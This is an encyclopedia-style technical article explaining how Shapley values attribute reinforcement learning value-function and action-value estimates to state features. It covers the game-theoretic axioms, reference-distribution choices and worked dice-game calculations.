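# Shapley-value explanations of reinforcement learning value functions

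## Value functions, state features and the Shapley formula

A Shapley-value explanation of a value function divides one number, an estimate of how much reward an artificial agent will collect from its present situation, among the pieces of information that describe that situation. Value functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule for dividing the number in 1953, as part of cooperative game theory, to share out what a group of players earn together. Suppose a driving agent's estimate is 40 points, and the average over the situations it usually meets is 30. The explanation might assign +14 to the clear lane ahead and −4 to the car's high speed, which together account for the difference of 10.

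### States, returns and critics

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes decisions in stages. At stage $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$, a description of its situation, and takes an action $A_t$. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$ and gives the agent a reward $R_{t+1}$, a single number. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and a process with this property is called a Markov decision process. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each available action in every state.

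A state is a list, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, and each entry is a state feature. In a gridworld, a toy environment where the agent moves around a grid of squares, the features are the agent's $x$ and $y$ coordinates. Tic-tac-toe has nine features, one for each square, and each takes the value X, O or empty. For an autonomous vehicle, one feature might be its velocity. The explanations assign credit only to features, so they can include only what the designer put in the state description.

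What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards from a given stage on:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If the agent loses 1 point on each of two steps and then gains 10 on the third, the return is 8 with $\gamma = 1$ and $-1 - 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2$ with $\gamma = 0.9$.

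Since chance enters both the environment and the policy, the return from a state varies from one attempt to the next, and a value function gives its average. The state-value function is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$,

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s],$$

and the action-value function, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and follows $\pi$ from then on.

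*Value of a Policy*, a page of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, points out that each of the two functions determines the other. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might take, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average of the immediate reward plus $\gamma V^\pi(s')$ over the states $s'$ that might come next. Both functions depend on the policy, which the superscript $\pi$ denotes. The same square on the same board has a high value under a good policy and a low one under a careless policy.

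An agent rarely has the environment's probabilities to calculate with, and so it learns its value function from experience. The simplest method is to record the return that followed each visit to a state and average the records. Most practical methods do not wait for the end of the episode. In Q-learning, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use as their example of a learning algorithm, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

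$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\Big(R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the newer one. With an old estimate of 5, a reward of 1, a best next estimate of 6, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the newer estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$, so the old estimate moves from 5 to 5.14. Repeated over many steps, this rule estimates the value of the best possible policy, while closely related rules estimate the value of the policy the agent currently follows.

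Practitioners call the learned approximation of the value function a critic. It is usually a neural network that takes the features as input and returns a number. That number can be wrong because the agent has seen only finitely many returns. Each update also adjusts the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next, so an error in the second carries over to the first. In addition, the network shares its parameters across all states, so its output for a state the agent has hardly visited depends on what it learned from other states. A Shapley explanation divides the critic's output among the features, including any error in that output.

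### Players, coalitions and the Shapley formula

A cooperative game consists of a set of players $\mathcal{F}$ and a characteristic function $v$, which assigns a number $v(C)$ to every coalition $C$, or subset of the players. This number is what those players achieve without the rest. (The game's $v$ is unrelated to the agent's $V$.) Shapley's problem was how much of the final result $v(\mathcal{F})$ to credit to each player, given that a player who achieves nothing alone may be decisive when combined with others.

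His answer looks at what player $i$ adds to a coalition on joining it, $v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)$, and averages this marginal contribution over all the coalitions that $i$ could join:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|\mathcal{F}| - |C| - 1)!}{|\mathcal{F}|!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big).$$

The weights become less mysterious if one imagines the players walking into a room one at a time, in random order. Out of the $|\mathcal{F}|!$ possible orders, $|C|!$ arrangements of those already inside, multiplied by $(|\mathcal{F}| - |C| - 1)!$ arrangements of those still to come, have exactly the members of $C$ in the room when $i$ enters. The fraction is therefore the probability that $i$ finds $C$ there. This gives an equivalent and often handier form,

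$$\phi_i(v) = \mathbb{E}_{O}\big[v(b^i(O) \cup \{i\}) - v(b^i(O))\big],$$

where $O$ is an order of arrival drawn at random, every order being equally likely, and $b^i(O)$ is the set of players who precede $i$ in it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put it in words as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, every member votes with their party, and a motion needs a simple majority. Let $v$ be 1 when a coalition can pass a motion and 0 when it cannot. No party has the required 51 votes alone, but any two do, so $v$ is 0 for the empty coalition and each single party, and 1 for every pair and for all three. The sum for party A has four terms.

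| Parties present before A | Weight | $v$ without A | $v$ with A | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three parties gets 1/3, because whichever party arrives second turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and each party arrives second in two of the six orders. A party with 2 seats thus has as much voting power as a party with 49, since the formula measures how a player's presence changes the outcome, and the player's size matters only through its effect on that change.

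### Four axioms and a uniqueness theorem

One could average marginal contributions with other weights (Banzhaf values, a rival scheme, do exactly that), so the formula needs some defence. The usual one is a list of conditions that any fair division ought to meet. Efficiency requires the contributions to add up to the whole difference between the result with everybody and the result with nobody:

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}} \phi_i(v) = v(\mathcal{F}) - v(\emptyset).$$

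Game theorists generally set $v(\emptyset)$ to zero. In model explanations, it is some other fixed number, called the baseline, and the contributions measure departures from it.

Linearity concerns a game built by adding up two others, $u$ and $v$, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each player's share in the combined game must be the same weighted sum of the shares in the separate games:

$$\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha\,\phi_i(u) + \beta\,\phi_i(v).$$

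Someone who averages two critics, for instance, can average their attributions, provided both games treat missing features in the same way.

Symmetry gives equal shares to two players who are interchangeable:

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v) \quad \text{if } v(C \cup \{i\}) = v(C \cup \{j\}) \text{ for all } C \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i,j\}.$$

Nullity gives nothing to a player who never changes anything:

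$$\phi_i(v) = 0 \quad \text{if } v(C \cup \{i\}) = v(C) \text{ for all } C \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}.$$

The Shapley formula is the only division that satisfies all four conditions. The proof starts with simple games, whose value is 1 when a coalition contains every member of some group $T$ and 0 otherwise. By nullity, outsiders get nothing, and by symmetry and efficiency, each member of $T$ gets $1/|T|$. Every game is a weighted sum of these simple games plus a constant, so linearity determines the shares in every game. For example, the parliament game is the sum of the simple games for the groups AB, AC and BC, minus twice the game for ABC. Party A's share must therefore be $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 0 - \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$, as before.

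The number of axioms varies between texts. Shapley used three in *A value for n-person games* (1953). Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* lists them as efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but its efficiency condition is stronger than the one above. It applies to any group $T$ such that players outside $T$ never affect the result, and requires the members of $T$ alone to share out $v(T)$. If player $i$ never affects the result, the condition applies both to the full set of players and to the full set without $i$. Both must share out the same total, so $i$ receives zero, and nullity follows without a separate axiom.

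With the weaker efficiency condition, nullity has to be a separate axiom. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek mistakenly describe it as a direct consequence of their other three conditions. Suppose the parliament changed its rule to require 67 votes. A and B could then pass any motion together, and C's votes would make no difference, so the Shapley shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Splitting the total equally would still give C a third, and it satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry in every game, so only nullity excludes it.

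*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a given game $v$ even if they are imposed only on games built by adding and subtracting subgames of $v$, the versions of $v$ in which only some of the players count. This addresses the concern that the axioms are stated for all games, while someone explaining a single estimate has only one.

### From games to value functions

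Statisticians brought the formula into data analysis by treating a model's inputs as the players. Lipovetsky and Conklin used it in 2001 to measure the importance of variables in regression, and from 2009 Štrumbelj, Kononenko and colleagues used it to explain individual predictions of supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's group first retrained the model on every subset of features, and later sampled values for the absent features from the data instead. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, a baseline plus one term per feature, and that Shapley values are the only choice of terms with three properties they considered desirable. One of these, consistency, replaces linearity. It requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution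 rises or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, the feature's attribution must not fall. They named the result SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which is also the name of a popular software package. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the method largely through that package. According to Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, most of the early applications, from 2019 on, applied it to an agent's policy, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to a state-value function in 2020 and 2021, all without asking what the resulting numbers mean for an agent that acts. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek developed their own framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), to address this question, and the 2025 paper extends it.

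To apply the Shapley formula to a value function, we treat the features of a state $s$ as the players and the critic's estimate $V(s)$ as the result $v(\mathcal{F})$. A coalition is a set of features whose values we treat as known. Learning another feature's value can lower the estimate, so a larger coalition need not have a larger value, and attributions can be negative.

The Shapley formula needs a value for every coalition of features, but a critic accepts only complete states. Tic-tac-toe has nine features and therefore $2^9 = 512$ coalitions, and the critic supplies a value for only one of them, the full board. Leaving a square blank does not mark it as unknown, because "empty" is already one of the values a square can take. Similarly, a speed of zero describes a stationary car rather than one of unknown speed. Lundberg and Lee faced the same problem in supervised learning, where most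 models also cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs.

Someone therefore has to choose a rule for the other 511 numbers. The uniqueness theorem does not determine that rule, because it assumes the characteristic function is already complete. The choice can change the credit substantially, as it does in the two parliaments. Both voting rules assign 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to the full parliament, and they differ only in the values they assign to the pairs A with C and B with C. Yet party C receives a third of the credit under one rule and none under the other.

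## Attributing a state-value estimate to state features

Beechey and colleagues fill in the missing coalition values by averaging the critic's estimates over all states that match the known features, weighting each state by how often the agent encounters it. For example, if the only known fact about a tic-tac-toe board is that the centre holds an X, they average over every board with an X in the centre.

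### The prediction game

Write $s_C$ for the values that the features in coalition $C$ take in state $s$, and $S$ for a state picked at random from the agent's experience. The characteristic function is then

$$v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\, V(s').$$

Here $p^\pi$ is the steady-state distribution, the share of its time that an agent following policy $\pi$ spends in each non-terminal state (a state in which it still has a decision to make). Conditioning on $s_C$ discards every state that disagrees with $s$ on a known feature and rescales the remaining shares so that they add up to 1. When all features are known, only $s$ itself remains, so $v_s(\mathcal{F}) = V(s)$. When none are known, every state remains and the result is the average estimate over all the agent's experience. By efficiency, the attributions therefore satisfy

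$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}} \phi_i = V(s) - \mathbb{E}[V(S)].$$

Beechey and colleagues call this the prediction game, because the features help someone predict the return. The agent always sees the full state and behaves the same way for every coalition. The estimate $V$ may come from the agent's critic or from an outside observer, and it need not be accurate.

Why an average, and why this one? The justification is a result that Beechey and colleagues list as Proposition 43: among all functions that use only the features in $C$, the conditional average is the closest to $V$ in mean squared error. To prove it, let $m(S_C) = \mathbb{E}[V(S) \mid S_C]$ be the conditional average and $g(S_C)$ any rival estimate. Writing $V - g$ as $(V - m) + (m - g)$, squaring, and averaging over the steady-state distribution gives

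$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V-g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(V-m)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(m-g)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V-m)(m-g)\big].$$

The last term is zero because, within any group of states that share the same known values, $m - g$ is constant and $V - m$ averages to zero, since $m$ is the group's mean. The first term does not depend on $g$, so only the middle term can be reduced by the choice of $g$. It reaches its minimum of zero when $g$ equals $m$ for every combination of known values the agent meets. An estimate that differs from the conditional average by 0.1 everywhere adds 0.01 to the mean squared error.

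The proposition depends on measuring closeness by squared error and weighting states by the steady-state distribution. Under absolute error, the best estimate would be the median value of the matching states, and other weights would give other averages. Beechey and colleagues treat the conditional average as a well-founded option but allow others, including the interventional average, which draws the unknown features independently of the known ones.

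### Two dice

A small dice game from the same paper illustrates the full calculation. Each episode starts with a roll of two fair dice. The agent may re-roll either die, both or neither, and then the episode ends with probability one half. If it continues, the agent chooses again. When it ends, the agent receives 1 point if the dice total 10 or more, and nothing otherwise. Rewards are not discounted, so the value of a state is the probability of finishing on 10 or more. The state has two features, the first die and the second.

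According to Beechey and colleagues, the optimal policy keeps 5s and 6s and re-rolls 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s. This needs one correction. A 4 next to a 6 already totals 10, and an agent that keeps both dice is certain to win. The paper's own figures agree with the corrected policy. Take the state (3,6), in which the agent re-rolls the 3. The new number is 4, 5 or 6 half the time, which makes a winning pair, and otherwise the agent is back where it was. Its value $x$ therefore satisfies

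$$x = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 x\big), \qquad x = \tfrac23,$$

where the first product covers the case in which the episode ends at once. The paper prints 0.67. Had the agent re-rolled the 4 in (4,6) as well, the value of (3,6) would have been 5/8, or 0.63.

In the steady-state distribution, half of the states in which the agent decides are opening rolls, because an episode contains two decisions on average. The other half follow an earlier decision. Let $L$ be the share of all decision states in which both dice show 4 or less. Such a pair can arise only as an opening roll or when the agent re-rolls both dice, which it does only from another such pair. Either roll produces one with probability $\tfrac{16}{36}$, so $L = \tfrac{16}{36}\big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 L\big)$, which gives $L = \tfrac27$. The same reasoning gives the other shares.

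| Dice | Number of states | The policy re-rolls | Value | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 4 or less | 16 | both dice | 0.36 | 29% |
| A 5 with a 4 or less | 8 | the lower die | 0.50 | 21% |
| A 6 with a 3 or less | 6 | the lower die | 0.67 | 14% |
| Total of 10 or more | 6 | neither | 1.00 | 36% |

Winning pairs make up a sixth of opening rolls but more than a third of the agent's experience, because the agent keeps them. Weighting the values by the last column gives 0.66, the average value when no features are known.

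Suppose only the first die is known, and it shows 3. Among the states the agent meets with a 3 on the first die, the second die shows 4 or less in 59% of cases, 5 in 22% and 6 in 20%. The average value of these states is 0.45. (Minimizing absolute error would instead give their median, 0.36.) If only the second die is known, and it shows 6, the average is 0.90. This average is so high because the agent's choices usually leave a 6 paired with another high die. The other die shows 4, 5 or 6 in 71% of these cases, compared with 50% for a fresh roll. Knowing that one die is a 6 therefore also gives information about the other die, and the conditional average credits the 6 with that information.

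The four coalition values for (3,6) are therefore 0.66 with nothing known, 0.45 with the 3, 0.90 with the 6, and 0.67 with both. Two features can arrive in two orders, so each attribution is the average of two marginal contributions:

$$\phi_{3} = \tfrac12\big[(0.45 - 0.66) + (0.67 - 0.90)\big] = -0.22,$$

$$\phi_{6} = \tfrac12\big[(0.90 - 0.66) + (0.67 - 0.45)\big] = +0.23.$$

This state is almost exactly average for the agent, with an estimate of 0.67 against an average of 0.66. The two contributions are large but nearly cancel, adding up to the difference of 0.01. In (1,1), the estimate is 0.36, which is 0.30 below the average, and each die receives −0.15.

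Beechey and colleagues computed the attributions for all 36 states and found that a die receives a negative attribution exactly when the optimal policy re-rolls it. This holds even for the exception, (4,6), where the agent keeps the 4. Adding the 4 first lowers the estimate from 0.66 to 0.59, but adding it after the 6 raises the estimate from 0.90 to 1, and its attribution is about +0.01. In (4,5), where the agent re-rolls the 4, the 4 receives −0.17.

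They suggest that prediction explanations might therefore inform control by pointing to features the agent should try to change. The dice game suits this idea unusually well because the agent can re-roll either die without changing the other. The definition of the prediction game does not refer to actions, so the match between explanations and useful actions has to be checked in each new environment. Even in the dice game, the match depends on the choice of reference, as a variation below illustrates.

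### The baseline and the reference distribution

The explanation is contrastive because attributions measure departures from the baseline, which is 0.66 in the dice game. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Shapley values answer the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where $f(x)$ is the output being explained and $E(f(x))$ is the average output. They do not explain why an estimate is high in absolute terms.

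In another example from Beechey and colleagues, a vehicle passes two junctions on its way to a destination, and a road sign at each one displays a direction and a distance. The vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 10 on arrival, so the value is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. It spends equal time at both, so the baseline is 8.5. At the first junction, direction and distance each receive −0.25. These attributions are negative, even though the vehicle is on a shortest route and will certainly arrive, because the only other state it visits has a higher value. If every state had the same value, high or low, all the attributions would be zero, so a reader who saw only the attributions could not tell an agent that always does well from one that always does badly.

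*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* adds that there may be no input whose output equals the average. Here, no junction has the value 8.5. In the dice game, the four possible values are 0.36, 0.50, 0.67 and 1, and none equals the exact baseline of 0.6616. When people ask why something happened, they usually have a particular alternative in mind, but here the alternative is an average that never occurs.

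The distribution that supplies the baseline and the conditional averages is called the reference distribution, or background distribution. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that whoever asks for the explanation should choose it deliberately, to fit the comparison they want. For a value function, the steady-state distribution fits the question of why this state looks better or worse than the agent's usual situation. Someone else may want to know why (3,6) looks better or worse than a typical opening roll, and for that question all 36 pairs should count equally. The values of the states do not change, but their averages do. The baseline falls to 0.55, the average with the 3 known is 0.43, and the average with the 6 known is 0.83. The attributions become

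$$\phi_{3} = \tfrac12\big[(0.43 - 0.55) + (0.67 - 0.83)\big] \approx -0.14,$$

$$\phi_{6} = \tfrac12\big[(0.83 - 0.55) + (0.67 - 0.43)\big] \approx +0.26.$$

The state, the critic and the Shapley formula are the same as before, but the 3 has lost more than a third of its negative attribution, and the previously average state is now 0.12 better than its reference. The two pairs of numbers measure different quantities. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that different background distributions define different target Shapley values, so collecting more samples from one distribution will not bring the result closer to the other's. Practitioners often compress a large background dataset into a few cluster centres to save time, which also changes the target, because the attributions then refer to the compressed distribution.

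For ordinary predictive models, *RelShap* (2026) treats the effect of choosing between the training data and the full dataset as negligible when the two have similar distributions. The risk it identifies is a shift between the reference and the data the model learned from. Such shifts arise easily in reinforcement learning, because the agent's own policy generates the data and keeps changing.

Old data are the most common source of reference states. Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on samples from it, so the buffer is a convenient reference, but it mixes states visited by a series of earlier policies. In the dice game, an untrained agent that chooses among its four options at random produces all 36 pairs equally often, because its decision to re-roll does not depend on the dice values. Its data would therefore give exactly the opening-roll reference. If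 half the buffer came from that agent and half from the trained one, the baseline would be 0.60 and the attributions for (3,6) would be −0.19 and +0.25. These attributions would compare (3,6) with a mixture of the two agents' states, a comparison nobody intended to make.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct for this by weighting each stored state. The weight was the current policy's probability of the action the agent took there, divided by the old policy's probability of that action. They tested this on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. They approximated the agent's action probabilities under partial information, which use the same kind of conditional average as the prediction game. Over 20 runs, weighting gave a lower error than the raw buffer, but fresh data from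 the final policy was still more accurate.

There is a reason to expect only limited help from such weights. They compare actions, whereas the mismatch lies in how often each state occurs. Provided the old policy gives some chance to every action the new one might take, the ratio averages to exactly 1 over the actions the old policy could have taken in a given state:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(s,a)} = \sum_a \pi(s,a) = 1.$$

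With enough data, the weighting does not change the relative frequency of states. The improvement in the Mastermind test probably comes partly from the finite buffer, where the weighting gives more weight to stored states in which the old agent happened to act like the new one. Weighting by the ratio of the two agents' state frequencies instead would remove the mismatch, but Beechey and Şimşek note that neither frequency is known explicitly. They also point out that a buffer covers the true distribution only sparsely in high-dimensional state spaces.

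Exploration has a similar effect even when the data are recent. During training, agents commonly take some actions at random to discover better ones. A dice agent that does this sometimes throws away a winning pair, so winning pairs are rarer in its log than in the steady-state distribution of its final policy, and the baseline moves from 0.66 towards 0.55. Someone explaining the final policy's value function should collect the reference states with exploration switched off, or state that the comparison is with the exploring agent.

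Including terminal states is an easier mistake to overlook. Beechey and colleagues exclude them from the steady-state distribution, but logs often include them. No reward follows a terminal state, so its value is zero. A dice episode has on average two decision states and one final state, and if all three count, the baseline drops from 0.66 to 0.44. The state (3,6) would then appear to be 0.23 above average. In practice the result may be worse, because many training algorithms use zero as the value of a terminal state instead of the critic's output. The critic is then never trained on these states, and its output for them can be any number.

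The reference can still be wrong after the terminal states are removed. A log usually stores each transition as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. If someone builds the reference from the next states and drops the terminal ones, every opening roll is missing, since no transition leads to it. In the dice game, this raises the baseline to 0.78, and the attribution of the 5 in (4,5) changes from +0.01 under the full steady-state distribution to −0.08. The agent still keeps the 5, so the rule that negative attributions mark the dice to re-roll no longer holds. *The Explanation Game* reports that a feature's attributions may have opposite signs relative to different references.

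### Averaging over many states

An attribution belongs to one state. Anyone who wants to know how much a feature matters to the critic overall will be inclined to compute its attribution in many states and take the mean. If the states come from the steady-state distribution, that mean is zero for every feature. Beechey and colleagues state this as Corollary 46, and it follows from the way conditional averages behave. Fix a coalition $C$ and average its value over all the states the agent meets:

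$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi}\big[v_s(C)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[V(S) \mid S_C\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}[V(S)].$$

If states are grouped by any set of features, the average of the group means, weighted by group size, is the overall mean. The coalitions $C$ and $C \cup \{i\}$ therefore have the same mean value, so the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to $C$ averages to zero. The attribution $\phi_i$ is a fixed weighted sum of these contributions, so $\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi}[\phi_i] = 0$.

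Efficiency implies that the sum of all features' attributions averages to zero, but it still allows one feature to have a positive mean attribution and another a negative one. The conditional averages rule this out by making each feature's mean attribution zero.

Because of the corollary, the signed mean cannot measure a feature's overall importance. It is zero both for a feature that fully determines the critic's estimate and for one that the critic never uses. It can still serve as a check, because a signed mean far from zero shows that the reference states differ from the states being averaged over or that the conditional averages are poorly approximated. For example, if someone takes the reference from the opening rolls but averages the attributions over the trained agent's experience, each die has a mean of +0.06. These means reflect the difference between the two sets of states, not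 the importance of the dice. They add up to 0.11, which is the average value in the agent's experience, 0.66, minus the average value of an opening roll, 0.55.

The mean of signed attributions is still informative when taken over a selected part of the experience. Beechey and colleagues mention selecting states that share a particular feature value. In the dice game, grouping the first die's attributions by the number it shows gives sensible results.

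| First die shows | Share of time | Mean attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 37% | −0.20 |
| 4 | 15% | −0.08 |
| 5 | 24% | +0.11 |
| 6 | 24% | +0.23 |

The values in the last column, weighted by the middle column, necessarily average to zero. A single mean over all states hides how the attribution changes with the feature's value, which is the useful information.

To get one number per feature, practitioners usually take the mean of the absolute values of its attributions, which is 0.17 for each die. This measures how far knowing that die typically moves the estimate, in units of return, so features can be ranked by the size of their effect. It does not show the direction of the effect, and the means for the separate features need not sum to the estimate's average distance from the baseline. Here they sum to 0.34, while the estimate differs from the baseline by only 0.24 on average.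 The excess comes from states such as (3,6), where contributions of −0.22 and +0.23 almost cancel in the estimate but add up when their signs are removed. Sampling error also inflates the measure. If a feature's true attribution is zero in every state and the approximations scatter around zero, the signed errors cancel in an ordinary mean but the absolute errors do not, so the feature appears to matter.

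A different kind of summary treats the agent's whole experience as a single game. For supervised models, Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2020 to divide a model's average loss among its features. The same method applies to a critic, with the squared error of Proposition 43 as the loss. When no features are known, the best estimate of $V$ is the baseline, and its mean squared error is the variance of the critic's estimates, which is 0.073 in the dice game. Knowing one die reduces the error to 0.038, and knowing both reduces it to zero. Since the dice are interchangeable, each receives half of the total reduction. In this game no contribution is negative, because the best estimate can ignore extra features, and the contributions add up to the variance. They measure how much each feature helps to reconstruct the critic's estimates across the agent's experience.

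## Attributing action values and differences between actions

The prediction game explains why the critic assigns a high or low value to a state. People also ask about actions, such as why re-rolling a die has a high estimated value, or a higher one than keeping it. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ provides these estimates, and the prediction game extends to it with one addition.

### The action-value game

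Beechey and colleagues defined the action-value version in 2023. Its characteristic function is

$$v_{s,a}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\, Q(s',a).$$

Every term of the sum uses the value of the same action $a$, even in states $s'$ where the policy would select a different action. The policy determines the weight of each state. The baseline is the average value of $a$ over the states the agent visits.

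In the dice game, re-rolling the first die replaces its number, so the value of this action depends only on the second die. The value is 0.67 if the second die shows a 6, 0.50 for a 5, 0.33 for a 4 and 0.22 for anything lower, and it averages 0.41 over the agent's experience. In the state (3,6), the 6 receives an attribution of +0.27 and the 3 receives −0.01. The 3's attribution is not exactly zero because, in the agent's experience, a 3 on one die tends to occur with slightly lower numbers on the other.

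### Rarely chosen actions

The trained dice agent re-rolls the first die alone in only 18% of the states it meets. So 82% of the values in the average are for an action the agent does not take in that state, and these are the values it has had the least opportunity to learn. Q-learning corrects the estimate only for the action just taken. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, point out that action values typically start near zero and may need many updates to reach their true values, and that learning algorithms usually update each state-action pair independently. If the agent never tries a pair, its value stays where it started in a table but drifts in a neural network as the shared parameters change.

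As an extreme case, suppose the dice agent's table is exact for every action its policy takes and still zero for all others. The value of re-rolling the first die in (3,6) is still exactly 0.67, because the agent does re-roll it there. But the average value of this action drops from 0.41 to 0.10, and the attributions become +0.31 for the 3 and +0.26 for the 6. The 3, which used to receive almost nothing, now receives the larger share because a low first die marks the states in which the agent has tried re-rolling it. The attribution therefore partly reflects which actions the agent tends to take.

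Attributions can therefore be inaccurate even when the critic's estimate for the explained state is accurate. If a simulator is available, one can check the critic's estimates for other states by starting from sampled reference states, forcing action $a$, then following the policy and comparing the returns with those estimates.

### Why one action is rated above another

According to Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, people rarely ask "why P?" in isolation. They ask "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q the foil, and the choice of foil determines which causes count as an explanation. For a critic, the fact might be that the agent rates action $a$ at $Q(s,a)$, with another action $b$ as the foil. The quantity to explain is then the difference between their values. Its characteristic function splits in two, because the average of a difference is the difference of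 the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(S,a) - Q(S,b) \mid S_C = s_C\big] = v_{s,a}(C) - v_{s,b}(C).$$

The linearity axiom, with weights 1 and −1, then gives

$$\phi_i(v_{s,a} - v_{s,b}) = \phi_i(v_{s,a}) - \phi_i(v_{s,b}).$$

Subtracting the attributions of one action from those of another therefore explains any preference between them. Replacing $Q(s,b)$ with $V(s)$ gives the attributions of the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better $a$ is than what the policy does on average. The results for (3,6) follow, with differences taken before rounding.

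| Quantity explained | Value in (3,6) | Average value | Attribution of the 3 | Attribution of the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ of re-rolling the first die | 0.67 | 0.41 | −0.01 | +0.27 |
| $Q$ of keeping both dice | 0.33 | 0.51 | −0.38 | +0.20 |
| Re-rolling minus keeping | 0.33 | −0.10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| $V$ | 0.67 | 0.66 | −0.22 | +0.23 |
| Advantage of re-rolling | 0.00 | −0.25 | +0.21 | +0.04 |

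The 3 lowers the state's value by 0.22, yet it accounts for most of the preference for re-rolling. This is the sensible answer to "why re-roll rather than keep?", and the attributions of $V$ alone do not give it.

These attributions also have a baseline. Keeping both dice is on average 0.10 better than re-rolling the first, since the agent often holds a winning pair. The attributions of the difference therefore add up to 0.43, although the difference in this state is 0.33. The policy re-rolls the 3, so the advantage is zero, but the attributions in the advantage row add up to 0.25 because that action is on average 0.25 worse than the agent's own choice.

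The subtraction is valid only if both actions use the same reference distribution. If the attributions for re-rolling came from the agent's experience and those for keeping came from opening rolls, the 3 would get +0.22 instead of +0.36, and part of that number would reflect the different sets of states. Sharing a reference takes little extra computation with a deep Q-network because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it outputs the values of all discrete actions in one pass, so each sampled state can be used for every action. If an action is not always available, the reference should include only states where both actions are possible. In tic-tac-toe, for example, marking the centre has no defined value once the centre is occupied, so a comparison with marking a corner should average both actions over boards where both squares are free.

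A related result suggests a theoretical reason to compare two actions by subtracting their attributions. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) explains why one argument ends up stronger than another in a network of arguments that support or attack one another. It proves that a contrastive attribution must equal the difference of two ordinary attributions if it is anti-symmetric, additive and calibrated to a plausible attribution of single arguments. The paper does not discuss value functions, but Shapley values are one of the three attribution methods it considers. Subtraction also reduces computation, since an agent with 10 actions has 45 pairs to compare but needs only 10 sets of attributions.

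### Where linearity stops

The linearity of Shapley values applies only to sums with fixed weights. In $V(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a)$, the weights are the policy's probabilities, which change from state to state. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, then $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$, and the attributions of $V$ do not follow from those of the separate actions.

Suppose two equally likely states differ in a single feature, and the two available actions have values of 10 and 0 in the first state and 0 and 10 in the second. The agent observes the feature and picks the better action each time, so $V$ is 10 in both states and the feature receives an attribution of 0. In the first state, the better action has a value of 10, but its average value over both states is 5, so the feature receives +5 for that action. It receives −5 for the other action and +10 for the difference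 between them.

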